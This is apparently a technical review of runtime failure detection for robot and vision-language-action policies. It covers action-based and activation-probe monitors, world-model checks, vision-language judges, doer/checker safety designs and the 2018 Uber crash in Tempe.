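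*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes FIPER, which combines two signs of failure, a run of unfamiliar observations and high uncertainty about the next actions. The box experiment showed that an unfamiliar scene alone need not be a problem. FIPER also needs no recorded failures, but its developers tested it only on policies trained for a single task.

### Using only the actions

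The monitor in *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes two numbers from the action chunks that the policy sends to the robot, without using batches, images or activations. One is the mean squared difference between the old and new chunks where they overlap. The other is the new chunk's magnitude, the square root of the sum of its squared actions.

Suppose an arm plans its movement along a line in chunks of five steps and carries out two steps before it plans again. The old chunk was 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1 cm, and the new one is 2, 1, −1, −4 and −4 cm. On the three steps they share, the plans differ by 0, 1 and 2 cm, so the mean squared difference is 1.67 cm². The magnitude of the whole chunk rises from 4.1 to 6.2 cm because the new one includes large reverse movements.

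A reversal is normal when an arm backs out of a cupboard. ActProbe therefore trains a small recurrent network on labelled successes and failures to learn which patterns precede failure. The network carries a memory from step to step, and it also receives the elapsed time and an encoding of the task description. It outputs a failure probability for each new chunk, and the monitor raises an alarm when the highest probability so far exceeds a conformal threshold. The default threshold is intended to limit false alarms to at most 15%.

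Huang and colleagues tested early detection by scoring only the first quarter of each run. ActProbe's AUROC averaged 0.76 over nine tests, 0.05 above the next-best monitor, which comes from *SAFE* and uses activations. On tasks absent from training, the lead was 0.09. This is fair evidence that actions carry early signs of failure, but when a failed run was compared with a successful one, the failed run got the lower score about a quarter of the time.

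The results on a real robot were much weaker. Huang and colleagues used a monitor trained on a simulated Franka arm to judge runs by a real Unitree humanoid. It judged 11 of 24 runs correctly, compared with five for the *SAFE* monitor and one for a single-sample version of STAC. But each run either succeeded or failed, so one of two simple rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have judged at least 12 correctly.

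### Reading the activations

When π0-FAST dropped a pot halfway through a simulated task, its activations moved into a region that also contained the activations of failed runs on other tasks. *SAFE* trains a *probe*, a small network that reads a larger network's activations, to recognize this region. To collect training data, developers run the policy many times, record the activations of its last layer, and label each whole run as a success or a failure. One version of the probe gives each moment a score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores over the run. Another uses a recurrent network. *SAFE* raises an alarm when the probe's output exceeds a conformal threshold, which changes over the course of the run.

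Averaged over four simulated combinations of policy and benchmark, the AUROC on new tasks was 0.78. The best alternative, which compares activations with stored ones from past successes and failures, reached 0.74. Using the probabilities that two of the policies assigned to their own outputs gave an AUROC of at most 0.62, so a VLA policy's confidence in its outputs is a poor guide to whether it will succeed. The conformal guarantee did not cover the experiments on new tasks, because the alarm limits were calibrated on familiar tasks and the new runs were not exchangeable with the calibration runs.

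Labelling whole runs also introduces errors. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and only goes wrong at step 70 of 100, the label "failure" is wrong for the first 69 steps. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, keep these easy-to-collect labels but train the probe differently. For each pair of a failed and a successful run, training pushes the highest score in the failed run above the highest in the successful one, wherever those scores occur. Training then treats the sharpest rise in the failed run's score as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

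On ten simulated household tasks, this method's balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of successes that cause no alarm) was about 19 percentage points higher than that of the same network trained with uniform labels. The gain was similar for π0 and for OpenVLA, an open-source policy. On a real arm, Park and colleagues report balanced accuracies of 91% and 97% on new tasks from two sets, compared with 80% and 88% for *SAFE*, an older probe. On familiar tasks from one of the sets, *SAFE* scored 99% and the new method 97%.

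### Measuring progress without recorded failures

Bhardwaj and colleagues train their probe on successful demonstrations alone. It estimates how much of the task remains. At time t in a demonstration of length T, the correct answer is taken to be 1 − t/T, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The probe is a linear formula fitted to the activations. The monitor compares its estimate, ζ̂, with the share that should remain if the run takes the average successful time, μ:

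s(t) = ζ̂(t) − (1 − t/μ)

Suppose successful runs last 20 seconds on average. After 10 seconds, half the task should remain. If the probe's estimate is 0.8, the score is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a limit.

This score depends partly on elapsed time. After 30 seconds, the expected remainder is −0.5, so any estimate above zero gives a score of more than 0.5. Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, so a timer alone would eventually catch many of them too, but the paper does not compare the score with a timer.

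In 600 simulated runs of the VLA policy π0.5, the probe's AUROC was 0.91. With the limit set for 5% false alarms, the probe had caught 19% of failures halfway through the run, 54% after three quarters and 64% by the end. The same paper tests several monitors on shared data, treating FIPER's two signs as separate monitors. The table gives the AUROC for individual moments, which measures how well each score separates moments after a failure began from normal ones.

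| Monitor | Trained on failures | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAC | no | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| FIPER, unfamiliar observations | no | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| FIPER, uncertain actions | no | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| *SAFE*, non-recurrent probe | yes | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Progress probe | no | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Unfamiliarity works poorly as a warning on new tasks, probably because almost everything about a new task is unfamiliar. On the real robot, the progress probe scored 0.81, while none of the others in the table exceeded 0.61. However, the robot results come from 20 runs per task, half of them failures. On a task of pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.84 without that task in its training data and 0.26 with it. A score of 0.26 means the probe usually rated failing moments as healthier than sound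 ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spills happen partly by chance and are hard to see, but this does not explain the 0.84.

PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built, has had no robot training. A progress probe fitted to it had an AUROC of 0.88 in simulation, compared with 0.93 for the π0.5 probe in the same test. Learning to predict actions seems to improve the signal, but a model that only interprets images already provides most of it.

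### Named features and a small robot trial

An alarm from an ordinary probe doesn't show what triggered it. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, try to explain such alarms with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. In OpenVLA, it converts each vector of 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, of which only about 50 are active at once. The researchers give a feature a name such as "gripper about to close" only if the description is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active. The name must then pass the same test on new runs.

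To test whether the policy uses these features, Ahmed and colleagues held them at a high value, one at a time, during simulated runs. For 12 of 14 motion features in OpenVLA, the share of steps in the feature's named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction. A feature that reliably predicts an action can therefore still influence it in an unexpected way.

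The monitor tracks whether each named feature is active, how often it has been active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has recently switched on or off. A logistic model turns a weighted sum of these measurements into a probability of failure. It learns from moments in successful runs and from moments in failed runs after the failure began. The designers set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of the successful training runs would trigger an alarm. The probability must stay above the threshold for three frames in a row to trigger one.

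Because the score is a weighted sum, developers can see which features raised it. In one simulated run, the feature for closing the gripper contributed 30% of the evidence, while no feature for a grasped bowl became active. But a language model using these feature records correctly identified the type of only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

In simulation, detection was almost perfect in some tests. With OpenVLA, the AUROC was 1.00 on one set of tasks, LIBERO-Spatial, and 0.89 and 0.92 on two others. With π0.5, the AUROC was 0.991 over four tasks, and the monitor caught 99% of 77 failures and gave false alarms on 3% of 88 successes. A monitor that used the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.988 and gave false alarms on 6% of successes, or about two more runs. Ahmed and colleagues also tested a plain timer, which raised its alarms a median of 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, depending on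 the tasks. The monitor that used named features took 10 to 28 steps, so it was detecting more than elapsed time.

They then tested π0.5 on a physical robot, which had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. The robot succeeded 8 times and failed 11 times, and all the failures involved the lid. The best monitor caught 8 of the 11 failures, a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, and gave one false alarm in the 8 successes. Its AUROC was 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00. On a second task, stacking cups, the best AUROC was 0.70, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.90, which includes the chance level of 0.5.

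Treated as simple proportions, 8 of 11 is compatible with a true recall from 39% to 94%, and 1 of 8 with a false-alarm rate from under 1% to 53%. The headline scores also come from the best of several versions of the monitor, and the best version differed between tasks. All the versions were fixed in advance, but picking the best one still tends to exaggerate its performance. The main version scored 0.70 on the stove task, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.95.

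Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weaker robot results more to short recordings than to the small number of runs. When they drew equally small samples from the OpenVLA simulations, the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. A failed run in simulation continues until the step limit, so about 65% of its frames come after the failure began. On the robot, the operator intervened after about two seconds, so the share was only 9 to 14%. If this explanation is right, the near-perfect scores in simulation depend partly on failed runs continuing long after the failure begins.

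### Alarms before the failure begins

In these experiments, an alarm at any time in a failed run usually counts as a correct detection, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Some of these early alarms are luck, because a monitor that flags one in eight successful runs would be expected to flag one or two of 11 failed runs by chance.

Others may reflect the starting position. All 14 failures on the cup-stacking task came from one arrangement of the objects, so a monitor could score well partly by recognising that arrangement. With OpenVLA, 7 to 21% of the alarms from a combined version of the named-feature monitor came before the failure began, compared with 29 to 38% of the raw-activation monitor's alarms on two of the three sets of tasks. Ahmed and colleagues take the lower percentages as evidence that the named-feature monitor responds to the failure itself.

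But an early alarm could also be a genuine forecast of failure, which is one of the main attractions of internal signals. It's hard to tell whether an alarm is a forecast, partly because researchers define the start of a failure differently. Ahmed and colleagues used the earlier of two times: when the robot last dropped the object, or when 90% of successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reached. Under this rule, a bad grasp may come well before the official start. Bhardwaj and colleagues marked the start by hand, while Park and colleagues had a language model annotate videos.

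A better test would start successful and failed runs from the same positions and compare alarms over the same number of seconds. Huang and colleagues' first-quarter test comes closer to this, but it covers more seconds of a long failed run than of a short successful one.

### Refitting the monitor and collecting failures

Activations have no standard meaning across policies, and retraining a policy can change what they represent. If it does, developers have to record new runs, refit the probe and recalculate its alarm limit. The stove robot used a separate fine-tuned policy for each task, so each policy needed its own feature dictionaries. Fitting one dictionary for the stove task took 1.73 million activation vectors. Customers cannot fit a probe if a company sells them a policy without access to its activations. They could use ActProbe, which needs only the policy's actions, but a version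 trained on NVIDIA's GR00T policy scored only 0.58 to 0.70 when Huang and colleagues applied it to π0.5.

Many of these monitors also need recorded failures. The robot experiments for *SAFE* used 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. Failures take longer to collect as the policy improves. At a success rate of 95%, 30 failures require about 600 runs. *SAFE* excluded one simulated task because the policy succeeded 98% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues moved and rotated objects to make π0.5 fail often enough in simulation, but failures produced this way may differ from those in normal use. Developers can set up STAC, FIPER and progress probes with successful runs alone, but they still need failures to test them.

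## What does a separate model add if it watches through the same cameras?

An activation probe can use only what the policy's encoder has kept from the camera image. A separate model has its own encoder, so it may keep details that the policy's encoder dropped. It can also process new images while the robot is still carrying out a chunk of actions and the policy isn't running. It can't use anything the cameras miss, so the experiments mostly measure how much more a second model can get from the same images.

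### Predicting the next image

CheckVLA compares the features of each new camera image with those its world model predicted from the remaining actions. The encoder that computes the features is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change. After each comparison, the monitor starts a new forecast from the real image, so each forecast stays short and errors have little time to build up.

Forecasts further ahead are usually less accurate, so the monitor scales each distance by what is normal for that forecast length. This is a learned version of the normalised residual. Suppose that in successful runs, forecasts two images ahead miss by 0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A distance of 0.35 then scores (0.35 − 0.20) / 0.05 = 3.

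A single high score may only mean that the gripper briefly hid the cup. A small network therefore takes in a window of recent scores, together with the position in the chunk and a short summary of the run so far, and outputs a risk, r, between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues trained it on successful runs, on the policy's ordinary failures and on runs that they had physically disturbed. The alarm limit is a conformal threshold that varies over the run:

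δ(t) = μ(t) + q σ(t), with an alarm when r(t) > δ(t)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the risk at time t in successful runs. The developers choose q so that at most 5% of similar successful runs ever cross the limit.

After an alarm, the policy plans again from the latest image. This takes about 0.3 seconds, while the arm carries out three more actions from the old chunk. In the paper's example, an object slips at step 15, the alarm comes at step 20 and the new actions take over at step 23. The arm therefore follows the outdated plan for 0.8 seconds after the slip instead of 3.5. The new chunk has to start with the three actions already under way, which avoids a jerk at the switch. After those three actions, the new plan keeps less of the old one the further the risk exceeds the limit.

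### How much the actions matter

To test detection, Liu and colleagues disturbed simulated runs of 12 household tasks. They counted an alarm as timely if it came after the disturbance and early enough for new actions to prevent the run from failing. The monitors below all had a target of at most 5% false alarms.

| Monitor | Timely recall | Task success after a disturbance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CheckVLA | 77.9% | 47.6% |
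| Probe of the policy's features | 68.6% | 43.7% |
| Disagreement between sampled chunks | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| World model without action input | 48.6% | 35.2% |
| World model trained with shuffled actions | 37.9% | 31.0% |

Without the robot's commands, the world model caught 20 percentage points fewer failures than the policy-feature probe, so having a separate model was not enough. A model without the commands can't tell whether a cup should be moving, and may rate a cup on its way to the shelf and a cup sliding out of the gripper as equally unexpected. With the commands, it can predict the movement to the shelf and flag the slip.

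The 9.3-point lead over the probe is harder to interpret because the probe read the policy's features only when the policy issued a chunk, while CheckVLA used every image in between. Some or all of the lead may come from newer images rather than from a separate encoder. Running the policy on every image would give the probe equally recent images, but Liu and colleagues calculate that this would take 382 extra policy evaluations per run. A run with CheckVLA takes 1.18 times as long as one with the unmonitored policy.

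Two other parts of the design affected recall, which fell to 62.8% when the forecasts didn't restart from each new image and to 66.1% when the monitor used only the latest score instead of a window of scores.

The alarms also improved the timing of replanning. A policy that replanned on a fixed schedule, about ten times per run, succeeded in 27.6% of runs over 50 tasks. When CheckVLA's alarms set the timing instead, with the same number of policy calls, it succeeded in 31.5%. Adjusting how much of the old plan to keep and adding a memory of past events raised the success rate to 36.1%.

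All these results come from simulation. The risk network had also trained on physical disturbances, the type of problem the detection test introduced.

### Failures of a confident policy

Liu and colleagues also sorted undisturbed runs by two signals: the policy's uncertainty when it issued a chunk and the risk that CheckVLA computed from its world model. About a quarter of these runs failed.

| Policy uncertainty | World-model risk | Share of runs | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
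| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | 52.0% | 12.0% | 25.2% |
| High | Low | 14.0% | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| Low | High | 25.0% | 48.0% | 48.4% |
| High | High | 9.0% | 45.0% | 16.2% |

In 25.0% of runs, the policy's uncertainty was low but the world-model risk was high, and these runs accounted for 48.4% of the failures. One reason is that the policy's uncertainty doesn't change between queries, so it stays low if the cup slips a second after the policy issues a chunk of actions. A policy can also have low uncertainty about a wrong plan from the start, as in the tests where STAC missed plans that were consistent but mistaken.

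Policy uncertainty alone was a poor warning of failure. It was high in 23% of runs, and 29% of those failed, compared with 25% of all runs. World-model risk was much more informative. It was high in 34% of runs, and 47% of those failed. But it was also high in about 24% of successful runs, far more than the 5% false-alarm target in the disturbance test.

Both signals were low in 25.2% of failures. Some of these may be failures that went exactly as the world model predicted. For example, if the policy aims two centimetres to the left of a cup, the world model predicts that the gripper will close on air. The next images show this happening, so the distance between the prediction and the images stays small. Because this comparison only checks whether actions have their expected effect, it misses failures where that effect is useless for the task.

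### Choosing how many actions to carry out

*Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification* is motivated by this weakness. Before the robot moves, its verifier, PAV, estimates whether the policy could still finish the task after carrying out the first part of the chunk. For a chunk of 50 actions, PAV predicts the policy's own features after 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 actions. A small network then scores the validity of each block of five actions from 0 to 1, and PAV multiplies these scores together.

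If the first four blocks have validities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60, the running products are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.54. With a limit of 0.9, the robot carries out the first 15 actions and then queries the policy again. PAV also adjusts the product for its length, which this example leaves out.

PAV learns these validities from whole runs labelled only as successes or failures. For a successful run, training raises the validity of every block. For a failed run, it lowers the product of the validities and adds a penalty that favours lowering a few of them a lot over lowering all of them slightly.

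On the simulated LIBERO benchmark, π0.5 succeeded in 94.65% of runs with PAV. When the developers replaced the policy's features with those of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, success fell to 87.00% and the number of policy queries per run rose from 14.0 to 22.2. A version that scored actions without predicting their consequences succeeded in 84.55% of runs. In this test, adding prediction in the policy's own features raised success by about 10 points over that version, compared with about 2.5 points for prediction in DINOv2's features.

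CheckVLA's separate encoder did better than a probe of the policy's features, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two experiments measured different things. CheckVLA's recall measures how often the monitor uses later images to detect a problem after the robot has started a chunk. PAV chooses how many actions to carry out and never compares its prediction with a later image. If a cup slips at step 3 of 15, PAV cannot detect it before the policy's next query. The CheckVLA experiments did not test prediction in the policy's feature space, and the PAV experiments did not measure slip detection. A robot could use both methods, with PAV choosing how many actions to carry out and CheckVLA checking them as they happen.

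The policy's features may also have helped for reasons unrelated to sharing an encoder. These features combine the image with the instruction, and PAV adds the robot's joint state. DINOv2 processes only images, so its features don't show which of two cups the robot should lift.

Another result from the same paper makes the need for prediction less clear. AutoHorizon, which chooses the number of actions using only the policy's internal attention patterns, matched PAV, succeeding in 94.45% of runs with 12.7 queries. On a real arm, PAV succeeded in 74.4% of 90 runs over three tasks, compared with 41.1% for the best fixed number of actions. The developers did not test AutoHorizon or the DINOv2 version on the real arm.

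### Other ways to score a forecast

World models can produce several kinds of warning, and only some of them require a comparison with a later image.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) estimates both current and future risk. The researchers first train a detector on successful and failed runs to rate the risk in the current image. They then train a predictor to estimate what the detector's features will be after the proposed actions, and the detector's final layer turns this estimate into a second risk score. The system raises an alarm if either risk exceeds its limit. In all four simulated tests, the combination scored better than either part alone on a measure that rewards early detection and penalises false alarms.

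ReAP's results, like CheckVLA's, show that actions are important. When the researchers gave the predictor actions from a different run of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. A version trained without action information reached about 60%. The predictor also did better with the detector's features, which were trained to separate success from failure, than with compressed DINOv2 features, with time-weighted scores of 0.68 and 0.64. The detector's features are separate from the policy's, so features don't have to come from the policy to work better than generic ones. In real-robot tests of folding cloth, stacking plates and picking up cubes, ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 80%.

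Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, train a world model only on normal runs and have it predict a range of possible futures. This lets them score failures by prediction error, as in CheckVLA, or by the model's uncertainty, which is the average spread of the predicted features. The uncertainty score is available before the next image arrives. On a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre, uncertainty identified 95.1% of failures and prediction error 87.5%, with nearly equal results on normal runs.

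Ward and colleagues suggest that a prediction can match the real image closely by chance even in an unfamiliar situation, and that a wide spread is a more reliable sign of unfamiliarity. But the test set had only nine failed and seven normal runs. Each failed run accounts for 11 percentage points, so the difference between the two scores, averaged over 32 ways of splitting the data, is less than one failure. A technician was also steering the robot remotely, so the test provides little evidence about errors made by a learned policy. In one recording, uncertainty rose before the robot dropped the cable, but it also rose when the technician broke off grasp attempts without any failure. Such attempts were rare in the training data.

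A different pair of scores can help identify the cause of a problem. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors a crane driven by a human operator. One network estimates properties such as motor strength from about three seconds of recent movement. A world model then uses them to predict the crane's next movement. The first score measures how far the estimated properties have drifted from normal, and the second measures the prediction error. A moderately weakened motor mainly raises the first score, while a knock to the load mainly raises the second.

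The test covered 80 normal runs and 160 with a collision or a weakened motor. Beddow and colleagues report average precision, which summarises how many alarms are correct across all possible alarm limits. With camera data alone, AWARE scored 0.77, the best alternative 0.61 and random scoring 0.17. AWARE also identified the weakened motor in 88% of cases. With precise motion tracking, the scores of AWARE and the best alternative were closer, at 0.93 and 0.90. Noisy measurements weaken the prediction error more than the estimate of the crane's properties. AWARE uses external cameras instead of the crane's own sensors, so it is closer to a separately sensed check than the other monitors here.

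Foresight, another monitor from 2026, examines a world model's internal features over a long run. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Foresight's developers train it only on the final outcome of each run, so nobody has to mark when a failure began.

| Monitor | What raises the score | Training data for the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CheckVLA | New images differ from the predicted ones | Successes and failures |
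| PAV | The predicted situation looks hard to complete the task from | Successes and failures |
| ReAP | The current or predicted situation resembles past failures | Successes and failures |
| Ward and colleagues, uncertainty | The world model predicts a wide range of futures | Normal runs |
| AWARE | Movement differs from the prediction, or a motor seems to have changed | Simulated movement and normal runs |
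| Foresight | World-model features resemble those of failed runs | Successes and failures |

Monitors trained only on normal runs can flag a rare but harmless situation as a fault. Monitors also trained on failures can learn to ignore such situations, but they may miss types of failure that aren't in the training data.

### Vision-language models as judges

A world model predicts what will happen next. A vision-language model can instead answer a direct question about the images, such as whether the cup is on the shelf. It needs no model of the robot's movements, and it can catch a failure that the world model expected. If the world model correctly predicts that the gripper will close on air, the correct answer to the question is still "no".

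The monitor Sentinel uses such a model for its second part. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) divides failures into erratic behaviour, which the comparison of successive chunks should detect, and lack of progress, which he leaves to the vision-language model. A robot that steadily wipes the wrong part of a table produces consistent chunks, but the video shows the stain is still there. However, the model takes 14 seconds on average to answer, and in that time a robot could carry out almost three of CheckVLA's chunks.

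Smaller models trained for the job are faster. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) adapts a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that answers in 0.18 to 0.20 seconds. The model uses the instruction and the last eight sets of camera images to estimate the current phase of the task, the probability of a failure and the probability that the task is complete.

RoboMonitor learns in two stages. The first uses 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings. Its training tasks include predicting future image features from the robot's commands and working out the commands from the change between images. The second stage uses a small number of runs in which people have labelled the phases, failures and completion. In use, the monitor no longer receives the commands, so it can work with any controller but can't compare what the robot was told to do with what happened.

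The first stage helped more with recognising phases than with detecting failures. With 52 labelled runs, RoboMonitor identified the correct phase 93% of the time, but its average precision for failures was only 0.46, compared with 0.59 for the progress model Robometer. With 100 labelled runs, RoboMonitor scored 0.72 and Robometer 0.68. Google DeepMind's general robotics model Gemini Robotics ER 2 scored 0.33 with a few examples and no extra training. A general model that describes scenes well may still be poor at spotting when a robot's task goes wrong.

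Ajith and colleagues then used RoboMonitor to trigger recovery behaviours. On a real two-armed robot packing reels, it caught 15 of 18 failures in 40 trials, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. In 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, it caught 11 of 12, and the robot recovered from all 11. RoboMonitor triggered no false recoveries in either setting, but with only 40 trials on the real robot, the true rate there could still be as high as about 7% of trials.

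### When the policy improves and the judge stays the same

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of successes and failures. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a test can become misleading as the policy learns, even if the judge never changes.

The researchers simulated an arm that places a four-centimetre cube in a shallow tray. The judge, the vision-language model Qwen3.8-27B, received one final image from a low camera in front of the tray and classified the attempt as a success or failure. The researchers focused on a failure called a "hover", in which the arm still holds the cube above the tray floor. In each training round, they ran 100 attempts, kept those that the simulator confirmed as successes, and refitted the controller's settings to them. They recorded the judge's answers but did not use them for training, so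 the controller had no opportunity to learn how to fool the judge.

They repeated this with 20 random seeds and compared the results with those of an untrained controller. Each column below covers 10,000 attempts, and the percentages are averages over the seeds.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
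| Hovers that the judge accepted as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts ending in an accepted hover | 5.0% | 0.9% |

Training cut the number of undetected hovers from 497 to 86, which made the whole system more reliable. But the judge now missed half of the hovers instead of a third, an increase of 18.9 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 28.1). Guan and colleagues use the term *coverage shift* for the way training changes which failures reach the judge.

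The cause was the rim of the tray, which stands 20 mm above the tray floor. It hides the gap beneath a cube held 15 mm above the floor from the camera, but not the gap beneath one held at 30 mm. In a separate test in 40 scenes, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. Training removed most hovers of both kinds, but it removed a larger proportion of the high ones, so the share of hovers below the rim rose from 31.3% to 52.7%.

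The changed mix of hovers above and below the rim accounts for almost all of the effect. With the untrained controller, the judge accepted 86% of hovers below the rim and 6% of those above it. Pooled across all seeds, 52% of the trained controller's hovers were below the rim. At the same acceptance rates, the judge would accept 0.52 × 86% + 0.48 × 6% = 48% of the trained controller's hovers. It actually accepted 49%.

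An earlier test had not revealed the problem. Using the same camera, the judge had correctly rejected every failure in the original test set, but all the hovers in that set were above the rim. Adding more cases of the same kind would not have exposed the weakness, but a few deliberately chosen near-successes would have.

Part of the effect comes from the controller, which uses the same height setting whether or not it lets go of the cube, so learning to release the cube lower also lowers the hovers. Its probability of releasing the cube is also capped at 98%, so some hovers always remain. When Guan and colleagues refitted the controller to all attempts, including failures, success stayed at 66.7%, but the share of hovers the judge accepted still rose to 41.4%. So more than half of the increase appeared without any improvement in the task. The main result also covers only one judge, one task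 and one camera position, all in simulation. A neural policy might leave a different mix of failures, which could be easier or harder to detect.

Developers can guard against coverage shift by testing the judge again on failures of the current policy. This gets harder as the policy improves, because there are fewer failures to test on. After training, each seed produced only 4 to 15 hovers in 500 attempts. Making the judge stricter can make the policy worse when the judge's answers also select the training data. In one block-stacking test with a smaller judge, a stricter limit discarded about two thirds of the true successes in a test set, and the policy's final success rate fell from 91.4% to 72.8%.

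A second camera angle helped more. In another experiment with the smaller judge, the researchers trained the tray controller on attempts the judge had accepted, and the controller succeeded in 75.6% of its final attempts. When the judge also had to accept a second view, its success rate rose to 94.0%, close to the 97.0% achieved with the simulator's verdicts.

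## How does a check with its own sensors work?

In the tray experiment, giving the judge a second camera view helped more than making it stricter. A check with its own sensors goes further by sharing none with the planner. It also needs a way to stop the robot without relying on the planner.

### A doer and a checker

Engineers often split a robot's software into a *doer*, which plans and issues commands, and a *checker*, which can block those commands. The doer may be a large neural network that nobody knows how to verify. The checker has a much smaller job, so engineers can test it thoroughly or prove some of its properties.

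Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević describe a version for self-driving cars in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation* and call the two parts the commander and the monitor. The commander uses its sensor data to work out where the car could drive, then plans a trajectory. The monitor works out the free space from its own sensor data, using simpler software. A final component passes the trajectory to the steering and brakes only if the whole trajectory lies inside the monitor's free space. Otherwise, a backup system takes over.

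The design puts the commander, the monitor's perception software and the final component in separate *fault-containment regions*, built so that a fault in one cannot spread to the others. Mehmed and colleagues used an automated proof tool to show that, as long as the commander and the monitor's perception don't both fail at once, the car receives the trajectory that a perfect commander would have produced, a different trajectory that a working monitor has accepted, or no trajectory. The proof assumes that the regions fail independently and that the final component, if it fails, outputs nothing. It doesn't cover a monitor that wrongly accepts an unsafe trajectory.

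Simple checkers tend to cause false alarms because they measure less precisely. Suppose the delivery robot must keep 0.50 m away from a trolley, and the planner chooses a path that passes it at 0.55 m. If the checker's coarser sensing places the trolley's edge 0.15 m closer to the path, the checker calculates a gap of 0.40 m and blocks a safe path. Mehmed and colleagues avoid this by sending the checker's free space to the planner, which then plans only within the area that both classify as free. The robot would pass the trolley at 0.65 m or more, and the checker would accept the path. Sharing the free space is safe even if the checker is faulty, because the overlap can't be larger than the planner's own free space.

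The Simplex design adds a rule that its simple controller must take over before the robot leaves the set of states from which that controller can keep it safe. The checker therefore monitors whether the robot is about to leave this set. The delivery robot followed the same principle when it braked early at the closed door.

### What has to be separate

A checker with its own sensor can still fail together with the doer if the two share something else.

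| Shared part | How one fault could defeat both |
| --- | --- |
| Sensor | A glass panel gives the planner and the checker the same wrong distance |
| Power supply | A blown fuse switches off both while the robot is still rolling |
| Clock | Late time stamps shift both distances by the same amount |
| Processor | A planning program that freezes the processor also stops the checker |
| Software | A bug in a shared library puts the same error into both position estimates |
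| Specification | Both use a stopping distance that somebody measured on a dry floor |

Engineers normally run the checker on its own processor and give it a direct line to the brakes or the reset switch, because a frozen planner can't act on a request to stop. The planner must also be unable to disable the checker. The robot should stop if it loses power or the checker's signal, for example through brakes that a spring closes when the current fails.

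Specifications are the hardest part to separate. Even if two teams write different software for different processors, someone has to tell both teams what the robot should avoid.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 pm on March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road was dry and had street lighting, and Uber's automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo XC90, with an operator in the driver's seat.

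The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but didn't treat the situation as an emergency until 1.2 seconds before it, according to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the investigation. In between, it kept switching her classification between labels such as "vehicle" and "other", which left it unable to predict her path. Its software also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The label affects the predicted path because a vehicle in the next lane will probably stay in it, whereas a pedestrian there may be walking across it.

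The delay used up most of the available distance. If the car was travelling at the 45 mph speed limit, or 20 m/s, it was about 113 m away when it detected her. Hard braking at 7.5 m/s² would have stopped it in 27 m. At 1.2 seconds before impact, only 24 m remained, too little to stop in even if the brakes had responded immediately.

The car also had a second system that could have braked, Volvo's collision avoidance function, which includes automatic emergency braking. It did not depend on Uber's labels or path predictions, so the changing classifications would not have affected it. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that this function was not active, because it worked when a person drove and switched off whenever Uber's computer took control. According to Streetsblog, Uber explained that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver, and that Uber could not at that time build its own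 system on top of Volvo's automatic braking. In testimony to a US Senate committee, the NTSB said that switching off Volvo's system removed a layer of safety redundancy. The only remaining check was the operator, who was watching a video on a mobile device.

Fortune (2019) reports that Uber later changed its software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. At 45 mph, a car travels 80 m in four seconds, about three times the distance it needs to stop. This claim is about Uber's revised planner, not Volvo's braking system. It also comes from the company that operated the car and already knew which situation the new software had to handle.

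### A simple detector beside a neural network

A car can avoid hitting an object without knowing whether it is a bicycle or a pedestrian. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds a checker on this idea. The system's "mission layer" is the open-source driving software Apollo, which uses neural networks to detect and classify objects. Its "safety layer" uses a geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering to find obstacles in data from a *LiDAR*, a sensor that measures distances with many laser beams. The algorithm uses no training data and doesn't classify anything.

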